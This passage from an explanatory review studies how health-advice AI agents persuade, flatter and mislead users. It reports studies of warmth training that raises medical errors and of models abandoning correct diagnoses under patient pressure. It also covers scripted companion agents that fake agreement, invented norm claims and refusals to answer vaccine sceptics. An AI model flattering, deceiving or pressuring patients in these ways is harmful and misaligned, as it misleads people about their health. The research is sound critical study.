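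Yuu raised doubts in the first two turns. For two groups, it accepted the advice in the third turn, and for the other group it stayed unpersuaded to the end. The researchers also varied whether people first had an icebreaker with Yuu, a five-turn chat about exercise, sleep or cleaning. Yuu talked about itself, showed empathy and asked questions during the icebreaker, and the persuading agent did not take part.

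The table shows each group's average change in attitude minus that of the group without Yuu, calculated from the differences Sasaki and Inaba report. Attitudes were on a scale from 1 to 5, and an asterisk marks a difference that could be due to chance.

| Yuu's role | Attitude change compared with the persuading agent alone |
|---|---|
| Persuaded, after an icebreaker | +0.27* |
| Persuaded, no icebreaker | -0.16* |
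| Unpersuaded, after an icebreaker | -0.36 |

Sasaki and Inaba conclude that advice is more persuasive when a second agent, Yuu, accepts it. This is true compared with a Yuu who keeps resisting, but neither version in which Yuu is persuaded did significantly better than having no second agent. The clearest effect was that an unpersuaded Yuu made the advice less persuasive.

People's own acceptance of the advice jumped in the third turn, when Yuu also accepted it. Part of this jump may have been recovery, because Yuu's doubts had kept acceptance lower in the first two turns than in the group without Yuu. People also rated their acceptance only after the whole conversation. Before the conversation, they had practised judging whether an agent had accepted an argument, so some may have guessed what the researchers were studying.

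Among people who saw Yuu accept the advice, the icebreaker increased attitude change by 0.425 points, which is unlikely to be due to chance. But in Schulman and Bickmore's exercise study, small talk with the persuading agent reduced attitude change. Rapport may work differently with a fellow listener, who seems to have nothing to gain from the outcome. That would be worrying, because a developer controls both agents, and a user who is wary of the agent giving the advice may be less wary of the other.

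However, other features of the experiment might explain the icebreaker's effect. The icebreaker made people talk about the lifestyle habit they had rated lowest, which could have made them more inclined to improve their habits in general. Yuu also used more excited language when it accepted the advice after an icebreaker, but tended to speak of feeling at ease when there was none. The icebreaker made no detectable difference to how persuasive people found the other agent, so these ratings again did not match attitude change.

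The wording of the questions also favoured finding a change in attitude. Beforehand, participants said how often they ate three meals a day or whether they considered nutritional balance. Afterwards, they said how often, or whether, they would like to do these things in future. Most people would like to eat better than they do, so some of the change in every group may reflect the new wording. This doesn't affect the comparisons between groups, but nobody checked what participants ate later.

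The researchers switched Yuu's instructions in the third turn, so it would have changed its mind whatever the other agent had argued. Yuu's change of mind therefore gives Elena no evidence that the explanation is convincing, although it looks the same as that of a real patient, which would give her some. A health agent that used such a companion without telling users that it would always agree in the end would be giving them a false reason to trust the advice.

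### A second opinion that contradicts the doctor

A companion who isn't persuaded can weaken the effect of good advice as well as bad, and so can an AI that disagrees with a doctor. In *When AI Disagrees*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave 135 US adults an online session about stress with "Dr. Alex", a language model playing a human doctor. Dr. Alex recommended cognitive behavioural therapy and offered to consult an AI assistant called CareBot, which either agreed or disagreed.

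Disagreement made the medical situation seem more uncertain, which reduced trust in the doctor. Agreement made the recommendation more credible but also made the doctor seem lazier, according to the study's abstract. A university news article about the study, *AI disagreement may shake patient trust in doctors* (Tutella, 2026), instead links perceived laziness to disagreement. The abstract is probably more reliable because it is the researchers' own account.

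According to Tutella, these effects appeared only among people who found Dr. Alex fairly human-like, and disagreement created the most uncertainty among people who believe machines are more accurate and objective than humans. The researchers did not randomise either perception. Participants were also talking to a simulated doctor about a fairly uncontroversial treatment, so someone who has known her doctor for ten years might react differently.

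A larger experiment suggests that the direction of an AI's disagreement with a radiologist matters. In *Patient Reactions to Artificial Intelligence–Clinician Discrepancies* (Madanay, 2025), 1,606 US adults imagined having a scan for lung cancer. They all read a radiologist's advice, and most also read an AI's, before choosing between an immediate further scan and a repeat scan in six months.

| Advice | Share who followed the radiologist |
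|---|---|
| Radiologist alone | 63.0% |
| AI agreed | 63.3% |
| Radiologist advised more testing than the AI | 64.5% |
| Radiologist advised less testing than the AI | 47.9% |

The AI's agreement with the radiologist barely increased compliance with the radiologist's advice. Its disagreement reduced compliance only when the AI gave the more urgent advice. In that case, 52% of people chose the immediate scan, compared with 37% of those who heard only from a radiologist who advised waiting. Those who received the conflicting advice also rated the radiologist lower and were less willing to recommend the radiologist to family and friends.

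This may reflect caution rather than deference to the AI. The higher estimate of cancer risk was 5% to 15%, and the lower was 1% to 2%. Wanting another scan is reasonable when one of two readers sees a suspicious lump. People also seemed to give the radiologist more weight, since more chose the immediate scan when the radiologist gave the warning (64.5%) than when the AI did. Still, an AI that often raises false alarms could lead many patients to have unnecessary scans and lose confidence in doctors who were right.

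Doctors can reduce this damage by the way they explain a disagreement with the AI, though some explanations are more open than others. Cheng Chen, first author of the Dr. Alex study, suggests that a doctor could say one of their tools has highlighted a few points worth exploring. This may protect trust, but it does not tell the patient that the AI disagreed. Co-author S. Shyam Sundar suggests pointing out the disagreement and giving possible reasons for it, for example that the AI's data came mostly from white Western patients and may not apply to this one. The patient can then use those reasons to judge which opinion to follow.

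### What people like you do

A single agent can cite other people's behaviour, for example by saying that most people recycle, or that most people of Elena's age take their tablets. Song and colleagues distinguish such reports about real people from norms that agents create by all voicing the same opinion. In their experiment, each agent gave its own opinion, and the apparent consensus existed only within the conversation.

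Other people's recommendations can make AI health advice more acceptable. The American Marketing Association's *Patients Trust AI More When the News Is Bad* describes five studies of why people are reluctant to follow medical recommendations from AI. Telling people how many satisfied customers recommended the service made them more willing to follow its advice and made health anxiety less damaging to their trust in the diagnosis. But customer satisfaction is weak evidence of accuracy. If an AI wrongly tells someone that her symptoms are harmless, she may be very satisfied until the symptoms get worse.

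A generative agent can also easily make claims about other people without data to support them. It could tell Elena that "most people on your tablets walk every day," and she would have no way to check. If the claim is invented, it is deception, even if walking would do her good.

Selective claims are harder to spot because they can be true. The agent might tell Elena that nine in ten people in her programme took their tablets every day last week, but count only those who logged their doses. That leaves out people who stopped both taking the tablets and using the app. The agent has even more freedom with the phrase "people like you", because it can define the group by age, illness or town, whichever produces the most impressive figure.

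Song and colleagues suggest that health interventions could use several agents to create social norms, and that adding more agents could make the same messages more effective. They think this is especially promising for younger people, for example in preventing teenagers from smoking. Their own results are a reason for caution, because the arguments were the same in every group and the additional agents gave people no better reason to agree. Such an intervention might make a teenager healthier, but it would work through pressure, on an age group that may be especially open to it.

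### When a true statement becomes pressure

Even an accurate statement about other people can make someone feel excluded. In Song and colleagues' experiment, a host agent summed up the discussion by correctly saying that the other agents all agreed. One participant said this made them feel like an outsider for a moment, and another felt like the odd one out. The summary drew attention to their position in the group without adding anything new about the topic, because they had already heard everyone's arguments.

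Elena's agent could make a similar mistake by telling her, accurately, that she is the only member of her walking group who has not logged a walk today. She learns only how she compares with the others, and perhaps that they can also see that she hasn't logged one.

Repetition can have the same effect. A figure about other patients may be useful the first time Elena hears it. If the agent repeats it each time she says no, without responding to her reasons, the agent is no longer informing her. Pressure from the walking group is easier to defend if she joined so that others would hold her to her walks, and if she can easily turn the messages off.

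An agent can also report what the minority does and why. Elena learns more from "Eight in ten people stayed on this drug, and most of those who stopped had a persistent cough" than from the first half of the sentence alone. She also learns that refusing is normal. Tsuchiya and Baba's results suggest that hearing from dissenters would reduce the pressure to conform but might also make some people reject good advice. Giving the dissenters' reasons may help, because Elena can then judge whether they apply to her.

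### Exercise partners that do not pretend

Simulated exercise partners show how an artificial peer can be fairly harmless. Many people like company when they exercise, but human partners are not always available, may be much fitter or slower, and can make a beginner afraid of being judged. A simulated partner is always available and can adapt to the user's level. In *Navigating the design of simulated exercising peers*, Silacci, Cherubini and Caon (2025) asked 16 university students aged 19 to 28 to design one, and the students produced four prototypes.

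The students described two roles, a coach and a companion, each with its own way of talking. They wanted partners to join the activity as peers, not just advise them from outside. They also objected to being deceived into believing that an AI was human. They found this eerie and said it would damage their trust and make them want to stop. Silacci and colleagues therefore recommend giving such partners the appearance of an animal or a cyborg.

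This design exercise with a small group of students did not test whether the partners would get anyone to exercise more. But the kind of peer influence it describes seems easy to defend, because the user chooses the partner out of a wish to exercise and knows that it is artificial. A cartoon fox that "runs" beside her offers company without implying anything about what other people do.

Silacci and colleagues found that a relationship of mutual care, in which the user also looks after the partner, could motivate people, but the recommendation to build such relationships carries some risk. A user may enjoy caring for a virtual fox that grows stronger as she exercises. But if the fox looks miserable whenever she misses a day, she may go for a run with a fever so as not to let it down.

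## How warmth and agreement distort and polarise advice

The opinions a patient brings to a conversation can also shape the advice she gets. Suppose Elena tells her agent that she feels low, blames her blood pressure tablets, and thinks garlic capsules would probably work as well. An agent trained to sound warm may be more likely than a plain one to agree. If it does, she may become more certain of her view, as may a user with the opposite view whose agent agrees with him. Across millions of users, this could push opinions about medicines and vaccines further apart. Researchers have tested these steps separately, with different models and mostly outside health, and the evidence is much stronger for the early steps than for the last one.

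### Training a model to sound warm

In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) trained five language models to sound warmer. The models ranged from the small Llama-8b to OpenAI's GPT-4o. They took 1,617 real conversations with ChatGPT and had GPT-4o rewrite each reply with more empathy, informal language and validation, while keeping the facts the same. They then fine-tuned the models on these replies, adjusting each model's internal settings so that it would imitate them.

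Each model answered test questions before and after this training. The medical questions came from MedQA, a set based on US medical licensing exams, and the researchers reworded them to sound like a user asking about a relative. The other questions covered general knowledge, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

The warm versions made more errors on all four sets. Error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on the medical questions, 8.4 on misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on general knowledge. The average rise was 7.4 points. The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, higher than any of these averages. The larger figures seem to come from particular models and from messages that also expressed the user's feelings or a mistaken belief.

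The warm versions still did about as well as the originals on standard tests of broad knowledge and mathematics, except that Llama-8b lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. A developer who ran only those tests could miss the problem. The warm models also gave shorter answers, but this explained little of the difference.

To test whether warmth caused the errors, Ibrahim and colleagues fine-tuned three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style that was direct, concise and emotionally neutral. The cold versions' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. Fine-tuning alone therefore does not explain the warm models' errors, although the warm and cold replies may have differed in more than warmth. Instructing a model to be warm, without retraining it, had similar but smaller and less consistent effects.

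Nobody knows exactly why this happens. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that models learn from human writing, in which people often soften the truth to be kind. The people who rate answers during training may also reward warmth over correctness. Neither explanation implies that a warm model must be inaccurate, and the models in this experiment are at least two years old. But the results are good evidence that a common way of making a model friendlier can also change what it tells people.

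Users may find it hard to tell warmth from agreement. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026) asked 877 people to rate chatbots after reading their conversations with users. The ratings of sycophancy fell into three groups: uncritical agreement, obsequiousness (flattery and eagerness to please) and excitement. Chatbots that seemed more sycophantic also tended to seem more empathetic. Readers disliked obsequiousness, liked excitement and had mixed reactions to uncritical agreement. A developer who picks the version users find most empathetic could therefore end up with the one that agrees with them most.

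### Sad users and mistaken beliefs

Ibrahim and colleagues also added personal remarks to the questions, such as the user saying they felt down, and sometimes a wrong answer that the user claimed to believe. The table shows how much the warm models' error rate exceeded the originals' in each case.

| What the message contained | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Question only | 7.4 |
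| Question and admiration for the model or deference to it | 5.2 |
| Question and any emotion | 8.9 |
| Question and sadness | 11.9 |
| Question and a wrong belief | 11.0 |
| Question, an emotion and a wrong belief | 12.1 |

Expressing sadness widened the gap more than any other personal remark. Anger, happiness and expressions of closeness to the model made no clear difference. The result on closeness is mildly reassuring for people who are fond of their health agent, but one friendly sentence is a poor substitute for months of conversation. The finding on sadness is more worrying, because people often ask about their health when they are frightened or low.

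The warm models were about 40% more likely than the originals to endorse a user's mistaken belief. But their error rate was 7.4 points higher even when the user expressed no belief, and a wrong belief widened that gap by less than four points. Sycophancy therefore accounts for only part of the harm. Elena's warm agent might agree with her about garlic, but it might also make a mistake about a drug she had expressed no opinion on.

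### Patients who dispute a diagnosis

Models without special warmth training also give way to patients. *The Patient Is Always Right?* (Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues, 2026) describes the case of Joe Riley, an elderly man with leukaemia. In 2025 a chatbot wrongly convinced him that he had a rare complication and that the treatment his oncologist recommended would make it worse. His son consulted two doctors who had written a study the chatbot cited, and both said the chatbot was wrong. Riley still refused treatment, and by the time he changed his mind it was too late to save him. One case cannot show how often this happens, or what Riley would have done without the chatbot.

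Manoranjan and colleagues tested nine models on 1,391 medical cases. A simulated patient described the symptoms, and the model listed its five most likely diagnoses. Over three more turns, the patient insisted on a different diagnosis without giving new medical information. The wrong diagnosis could be a plausible alternative, an unrelated disease, a problem with an unrelated organ or an invented illness such as "Avernex syndrome".

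The models adopted the patient's wrong diagnosis as their leading one in 23% of conversations, and in 32% when that diagnosis was a plausible alternative. They also often switched to a third diagnosis that neither they nor the patient had started with. The table shows results for four of the models.

| Model | Changed its leading diagnosis when the patient's was wrong but plausible | Adopted an invented illness |
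|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 29.5% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 41.5% | 2.8% |
| MedGemma-27B | 48.3% | 26.2% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 79.2% | 50.0% |

MedGemma is a version of Gemma with extra medical training, which seems to have helped but not solved the problem. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna power the free versions of two popular chatbots, so their better results matter most to the public.

How often models adopted the wrong diagnosis depended heavily on how the patient argued. They adopted it in 43% of conversations when the patient claimed to have a rare disease that doctors had always dismissed, and in 13% to 22% with each of the other three approaches, which included saying that another AI had confirmed the diagnosis. When patients only expressed doubt, without proposing a diagnosis, models changed their leading diagnosis in 65% of conversations.

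Changing a diagnosis is not always a mistake, because many of the cases were so hard that the first answer was probably wrong, and a good doctor would think again if a patient objected. The loss of accuracy on the easier cases, from MedQA, is better evidence of harm. After three turns of pressure towards a plausible alternative, the models' accuracy on these cases fell by 11 to 32 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna each lost about 12.

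High stated confidence did little to stop a model from changing its diagnosis. When the patient merely disagreed, MedGemma abandoned 27% of the diagnoses it had rated as most certain, and Llama-3.1-8B abandoned 94%. Elena therefore could not assume that an agent would keep its answer just because it had sounded sure.

These conversations were simulated, and the patients used more clinical language than most people would. The researchers switched off the models' extended reasoning, which might have made them more resistant or only better at justifying the patient's view. Still, other studies have found similar weaknesses. *Why LLMs Give In* (Ping, Çarık and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.2 million trials with five models and 500 medical questions. The models gave in to a false claim nearly three times as often when the user raised it to challenge an answer as when it was part of the original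 question. They also gave in more often to users who said they were doctors or medical students. Testing models with each question only once will therefore miss much of the problem.

*When Helpfulness Backfires* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2025) tested five models with requests that misrepresented equivalent drugs, for example by treating two names for the same drug as different medicines. The models had the knowledge to spot the error, yet some complied with every request. Instructions that allowed them to refuse and reminded them to recall the facts improved the results. Further training also helped, and the models then rejected nearly all such requests. This kind of sycophancy is therefore not inevitable in language models.

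### Agreement makes people surer

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied how agreeable advice about personal conflicts affects the people who read it. They first gave 11 models 2,000 Reddit posts about disputes in which other users had judged the writer to be in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases.

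In the most realistic of the three experiments, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. A sycophantic version of the chatbot endorsed what the person had done, and another version disapproved. People who talked to the sycophantic version rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale and were about half a point less willing to repair the relationship.

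The experiments had no truly neutral chatbot for comparison, because people tended to take neutral answers as agreement. They therefore cannot show how much of the difference came from flattery making people more certain and how much came from criticism making them doubt themselves. The experiments were also about quarrels rather than illness, and someone who wants to be right about an argument with her sister may be more open to flattery than someone who wants to know whether a lump is dangerous.

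In another experiment, Cheng and colleagues varied both the tone and the content of the answers. Agreement changed how right people felt and how willing they were to make amends, but a warm, human-like tone had no detectable effect on either. This suggests that warmth affects people's judgement mainly when it comes with a change in what the chatbot tells them, as it did in Ibrahim's experiments.

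Agreement can also mislead people without any false statements. Batista and Griffiths (2026) explain this with probability theory in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*. An honest source draws its examples from the world as it is, while a sycophantic source picks examples that would be likely if the user's hypothesis were true. On average, examples chosen this way fit that hypothesis at least as well as any rival explanation. A perfectly rational user who takes them for a fair sample will therefore become more confident in the hypothesis, whether or not it is true.

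The researchers tested the idea with a game in which people try to work out a hidden rule about numbers. Suppose the rule is "any three rising numbers" and a player guesses "even numbers that go up by two". If a chatbot offers 8, 10, 12 as an example, the player becomes more confident without learning anything, because the example fits both the rule and the guess. A random example such as 3, 7, 20 would expose the mistake, because it fits only the rule. Among 105 people who used an ordinary GPT model with no instruction to be sycophantic, confidence rose by 5.4 points on average. The effect was small and varied widely between people, but it shows that ordinary helpfulness can raise confidence in this way. Elena's agent could do the same by listing only reports from people who felt better after stopping their tablets, even if every report was real.

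### Why people trust agreeable answers

In Cheng's experiments, people rated the sycophantic answers as better, trusted the sycophantic chatbot 6% to 9% more, and were 13% more inclined to use it again. They often called it "objective", "fair" or "honest" when it had only repeated their own view. Those who saw the chatbot as more objective were more strongly influenced by its agreement.

Cheng and colleagues suggest that people enjoy having their good opinion of themselves confirmed, and then credit the source with good judgement. Earlier research found that people consider an algorithm fairer when its decision favours them. Many also assume that a machine has no reason to flatter anyone, so its agreement seems to count as independent evidence. When the researchers labelled an answer as coming from an AI rather than a person, people trusted it less, but it influenced them just as much.

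*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in three experiments with 3,285 people and four political topics. Participants saw sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and chatbots that challenged them as highly biased, and they preferred to talk to the sycophantic ones. They enjoyed these conversations because of the validation, but their attitudes became more extreme because of the one-sided facts. Removing compliments from a health chatbot might therefore make it less pleasant without making its advice more balanced.

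People seem to like agreement only up to a point. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) compared a chatbot about as sycophantic as typical models with one instructed to be more sycophantic. Users found the more sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable. The other experiments compared agreement with disapproval or challenge, so this result does not contradict them. People may like a chatbot that supports them but tire of one that approves of everything, and typical chatbots may already be close to the level of sycophancy they like best.

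### From extreme attitudes to polarisation

Attitude extremity describes one person, whose view hardens or moves towards the end of a scale, while polarisation describes groups, whose positions become more extreme and further apart. Suppose people who favour a new vaccine rate it 70 out of 100 on average and sceptics rate it 30. If an agreeable chatbot moves each group five points further in its own direction, the gap grows from 40 points to 50. But if the chatbot flatters both groups and also gives them some of the same facts, the supporters might drop to 67 and the sceptics rise to 38, which would shrink the gap to 29 points.

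Rathje and colleagues found that brief conversations with sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while disagreeable chatbots had the opposite effect. If sycophantic chatbots did this to people on both sides of an issue, the two sides would move further apart. However, Conlon and Schwardmann point out that standard models had no such effect in these experiments. Models sometimes shifted people's attitudes, but only when instructed to be especially sycophantic or disagreeable.

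Conlon and Schwardmann directly measured the gap between opposing groups. They gave each of 1,510 US adults ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how much money to share with a stranger or how to invest savings. Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then talked to a chatbot for about three minutes before making some of the decisions, and made the others without one.

The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, with 62% of the considerations it raised supporting the user's initial leaning. Yet people who leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than they did without a chatbot. The more sycophantic version brought them together less, but it did not push them further apart than having no chatbot. Of 249 expert researchers who made predictions beforehand, 82% expected the chatbot to widen the gap.

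This is probably because even a sycophantic chatbot passes on useful information. The gap narrowed more when the chatbot raised more opposing arguments and stated more facts. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that users expect some flattery and discount it. People who rarely used AI converged less, perhaps because they were less familiar with the flattery. Flattery also did not seem to make criticism easier to accept, which counts against the idea that an agent must be agreeable before it can tell people something unwelcome.

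This is the best evidence against the last step of the chain, but it may not apply to health. One task was about how much society should pay to cure a disease, but none was about people's own treatment. Participants had only just formed most of their leanings, whereas a parent's distrust of vaccines may be years old and shared by her friends. The participants also had no relationship with the chatbot.

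Longer studies of sycophantic AI are rare. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, by Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, reports five studies with 3,075 people, one of which lasted three weeks. Sycophantic AI gave users immediate emotional support but changed how they approached their closest relationships, so that dealing with other people felt like more effort. If Elena turned to her agent instead of her sister, she might lose someone who would have told her that garlic was a bad idea. The studies did not test whether these effects make anyone's views on health more extreme.

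### Does health advice depend on the user's politics?

A chatbot could also polarise health advice by giving different answers to people with different politics, even without asking how they vote. In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, Timoneda (2026) ran 7,500 scripted conversations with six AI systems. The simulated users revealed their opinions on a topic in small talk, asked a direct question about it and pressed twice for an answer. After these conversations, every system could place users correctly on a political scale for the three topics where their opinions ranged in five steps from one side to the other.

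The topic closest to health was abortion, although users asked about its legality rather than for medical advice. Timoneda scored the answers from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases). GPT-5.5 nearly always answered, and its average score ranged from 8.4 for strongly liberal users to 4.8 for strongly conservative ones. Google's Gemma refused to take a position with any user. Claude Opus 4.8 took a position in 35% of its answers to strongly conservative users but in only 3% of its answers to everyone else.

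The systems' responses varied much less on questions with a settled answer. On climate change, five of the six followed the scientific consensus whatever the user had said, while Grok conceded more to sceptics. In an additional test on vaccine safety, most systems also followed the evidence, although Gemma often declined to answer strong sceptics. Refusing avoids endorsing a false belief but leaves the people with the most doubts without an answer. All six systems adapted to the user's taste when asked whether pineapple belongs on pizza, so their consistency on other topics seems to reflect how developers built them rather than an inability to adapt.

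Smaller differences can arise even when the facts stay the same. *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (2025) compared answers about healthcare as a political issue for users with different stated identities. The content was similar, but the order, emphasis and wording changed. For example, one answer described Republican priorities as "market-based solutions" and another described them as "lowering costs". Such changes could help people by putting information in terms they care about, or mislead them if the emphasis hides something important.

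A user's politics can also affect answers on other subjects. In *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025), researchers entered typical Republican or Democratic opinions into ChatGPT's memory and custom instructions, then asked it eight questions on different topics. The answers varied with the politics it had inferred, and one set of recommendations included going to church. A health agent that stores information about its users for months would have far more from which to infer their politics.

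None of this shows that two patients with the same illness get different medical advice because of their politics. There is little evidence from direct tests, which would give a chatbot identical symptoms and medical histories, vary only the patient's political remarks, and compare its recommendations. On present evidence, chatbots are more likely to polarise the way people talk about health policy than to tell conservatives and liberals different things about whether a vaccine is safe.

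### Conversations that weaken false beliefs

Chatbots can also move people away from false beliefs. Timoneda notes that conversations with a language model reduced belief in conspiracy theories by about 20% in an earlier study by Costello and colleagues, *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024). In the vaccine trials, a short chat made reluctant parents more willing to vaccinate, at least for a while.

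These results fit the evidence on sycophancy, because the researchers had instructed their models to argue against the false belief or for the vaccine. Without such instructions, a model may agree with a user's mistaken belief and, as Manoranjan and colleagues found, may abandon a correct answer as soon as the user objects. The same kind of technology can therefore correct a mistaken belief or confirm it, depending on how its developers train and instruct it.

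Getting people to use a chatbot that challenges them is harder. Participants in the conspiracy experiments had agreed to take part in a study, but those in Rathje's experiments chose agreeable chatbots when given the choice. People may also dismiss a correction if they think the chatbot is biased against them. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) reports that ChatGPT became less persuasive when researchers led people to believe that it was biased against their political party. The effect did not differ significantly between Democrats and Republicans, and it was not detectably smaller among people who trusted AI to give reliable information. A health agent with accurate information about vaccines could therefore lose much of its influence over sceptics who have heard that it is biased against people like them.

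## The case for trust-building as a protection

Accurate advice doesn't help someone who dismisses it, so some designers see building trust as a way to protect users. Suppose a friend tells Elena that garlic capsules would let her give up her blood pressure tablets. If she trusts her health agent, she may tell it about the suggestion, take its disagreement seriously and keep taking the tablets without anyone frightening or shaming her. This argument assumes that trust makes people more open, helps them keep up a treatment, lets an agent contradict them and makes manipulating them less necessary. Researchers have tested the openness assumption most directly, and the results are weaker than many designers expected.

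### Telling the agent more

Suppose Elena's blood pressure stays high because she often skips her tablets. A chatbot without this information might tell her to ask her doctor for a stronger drug. If she trusts it enough to admit that she skips tablets, it can help her remember to take them.

Interviews with a computer character offer some support for this idea. In *It's Only a Computer* (2014), Gratch, Lucas and colleagues recruited 239 people to talk about their mental health with an animated interviewer that nodded, smiled and expressed sympathy. They told some participants that software controlled the character, and others that a person in another room was watching and choosing its replies. Among the 154 people they kept for analysis, those who thought nobody was watching were less afraid of being judged (16.5 against 18.6 on a questionnaire) and tried less hard to make a good impression.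 One person in the other group said of the observers, "I would have said a lot more stuff if they weren't there."

The character was equally friendly to both groups, so rapport cannot explain the difference. People seem to have felt freer because they thought they were alone. This supports making health agents private, but not necessarily making them lovable. The questionnaires also measured how people felt about disclosing, not how much they disclosed.

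Other research suggests that privacy matters to users. *Designing Chatbots to Treat Depression in Youth* (2025) reports that many young people expected to feel less anxious with a chatbot than with a therapist, especially when discussing sensitive topics, and saw chatbots as more private. In a survey reported in *Chatbot-assisted self-assessment (CASA)*, people were more comfortable giving a chatbot sensitive health information than identifying details.

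However, people do not always prefer to confide in a machine. In *Virtual Assistants are Unlikely to Reduce Patient Non-Disclosure*, Jorgenson, Ozkes and colleagues asked US students to imagine giving their medical history. The 113 students in the first survey were least comfortable discussing their social history, which included sex and drug use. A second survey asked 77 students whether they would rather give each kind of information to a doctor or a virtual assistant. On average, they preferred the doctor, except for social history, where they had no clear preference. Most individual students, however, strongly preferred one or the other.

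In a third survey, 144 students said they would be slightly less truthful with an assistant than with medical staff. Sexual health was the exception, but that difference could be due to chance. Jorgenson and colleagues suggest that patients see little point in using an assistant for privacy when it will pass their answers to a doctor anyway. They also question how much the earlier interviews showed. A companion paper on that research reports a difference in fear of only about two points on a scale from 12 to 60, and talking to an unseen person through a computer character may have been unusually awkward.

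The students were mostly 18 to 20 years old and fairly comfortable with most of the questions, so patients with more to hide might answer differently. In the third survey, students who felt more comfortable with the assistant than with staff expected to be more truthful with it, which also gives the protective argument some support. But this correlation does not show that a friendlier assistant would make people more honest.

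Alsaad, Alanezi and colleagues (2026), in *Can Medical Chatbots Trigger Disinhibition and Encourage Health Information Disclosure?*, used a more sensitive scenario. They asked 373 people to imagine a mental health consultation that ended with the question "Do you ever see or hear things that others don't?" The conversation was the same for everyone, but the other party was a doctor in the room, a doctor typing online or a chatbot. Average willingness to disclose was 4.78 with the doctor in the room, 4.23 with the online doctor and 3.85 with the chatbot. The gap between the chatbot and the online doctor could be due to chance. That comparison is also hard to interpret because many people in the online doctor's group thought they were dealing with a machine.

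Alsaad and colleagues suggest that people held back because they did not trust the chatbot. If so, people should say more to a chatbot that has won their trust. But the researchers did not measure trust, so their explanation remains a guess.

Real disclosures may differ from imagined ones. *Disclosure is not destigmatization* (2026) describes a study in which service members reported more mental health symptoms to a virtual interviewer than in the standard post-deployment assessment. Privacy could again be part of the reason, since the service members may have worried about who would read an official assessment. The article warns that people may confide in an AI while still hiding their distress from everyone else. If Elena tells her agent but not her doctor that she skips her tablets, the doctor may still prescribe a stronger drug.

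A closer relationship could even make people less honest. Gratch and colleagues cite research in which patients who talked repeatedly to a virtual character increasingly gave answers that made them look good, while those who used a text-based system did so less over time. Once Elena cares how she comes across to her agent, she may be embarrassed to admit she has skipped her tablets again. None of these studies tested whether disclosing more led to better advice.

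### Keeping up a treatment without pressure

A good working alliance is supposed to help patients keep up a treatment because they want to, but in the month-long study of Laura, a stronger bond did not lead to more exercise. A single session with a robot had a more encouraging result.

In *Effective Persuasion Strategies for Socially Assistive Robots*, Winkle, Lemaignan and colleagues recruited 92 adults to do wrist turns, an exercise for tennis elbow, with Pepper, a humanoid robot controlled by a hidden operator. People could stop whenever they liked, and the session ended after 30 repetitions. Everyone received the same instructions and encouragement, but the robot began with one of four short conversations.

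| Opening conversation | What the robot talked about | Average repetitions |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Itself, local transport and the weather | 15.1 |
| Expertise | The physiotherapists who programmed it, and facts about tennis elbow | 19.5 |
| Goodwill | How the person felt, with a sympathetic reply | 24.9 |
| Similarity | The person's exercise preferences, all of which it claimed to share | 25.3 |

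People did about ten more repetitions after the goodwill or similarity conversation than after the neutral one, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. The number of repetitions after the expertise conversation did not differ detectably from the number after any of the others. The robot therefore got people to exercise more without threats or guilt.

Goodwill and similarity may not explain the whole effect. The neutral conversation did not mention exercise, while the other three did. The goodwill robot also told people that the exercise would be easy or that it hoped they would enjoy it, which could have encouraged them whatever they thought of the robot. The experiment lasted one session and used wrist turns, a dull task that few people have strong opinions about. A friendly manner may have more influence on such a task than on a decision about a drug with side effects.

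The results also do not show that trust made the difference. The four groups did not differ significantly in how trustworthy or likeable they found the robot, and neither rating predicted how many repetitions people did. *Social Power in Human-Robot Interaction* (Hashemian, Paiva and colleagues, 2019) similarly found that two robots were about equally persuasive, although people saw their warmth and competence differently. Winkle and colleagues suggest that their questionnaires may not suit robots, or that the conversations may have influenced people without their noticing. If people did not notice the influence, it seems to have bypassed their own decisions more than supported them.

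It is also unclear whether the extra exercise helped anyone. The researchers had excluded people with problems moving their wrists, so most participants probably had no medical need for the exercise. They did more of it because the robot had been friendly. A patient with a sore elbow might do the same and make the injury worse. To show that rapport protects people, an experiment would also need to give participants bad instructions and test whether they refused them.

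### Friendliness without pretence

The similarity robot repeated whatever the person had chosen and had no exercise preferences of its own. If rapport depends on such pretence, it is a poor basis for protecting anyone from deception.

*Assessing and Addressing Ethical Risk from Anthropomorphism and Deception* (Winkle, Caleb-Solly and colleagues, 2021) reports how participants in the exercise experiment judged the robot's behaviour. The researchers explained why it might count as deceptive, then asked whether it was deceptive and whether it was acceptable. Only three of 52 people who had met the goodwill or similarity robot found its behaviour unacceptable. Many said the robot was obviously a machine following its program. One compared it to therapists, who ask how you are whether or not they want to see you.

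Some participants were more concerned about the robot's apparent abilities, and thought it deceptive for the robot to comment on their exercise if it could not monitor how they moved. This may be the more dangerous pretence, because a patient who believes the robot is checking her technique could repeat a harmful movement for weeks. The participants were healthy adults who had spent only a short time with the robot, so their tolerance doesn't show that the same behaviour would be harmless to a lonely or confused patient.

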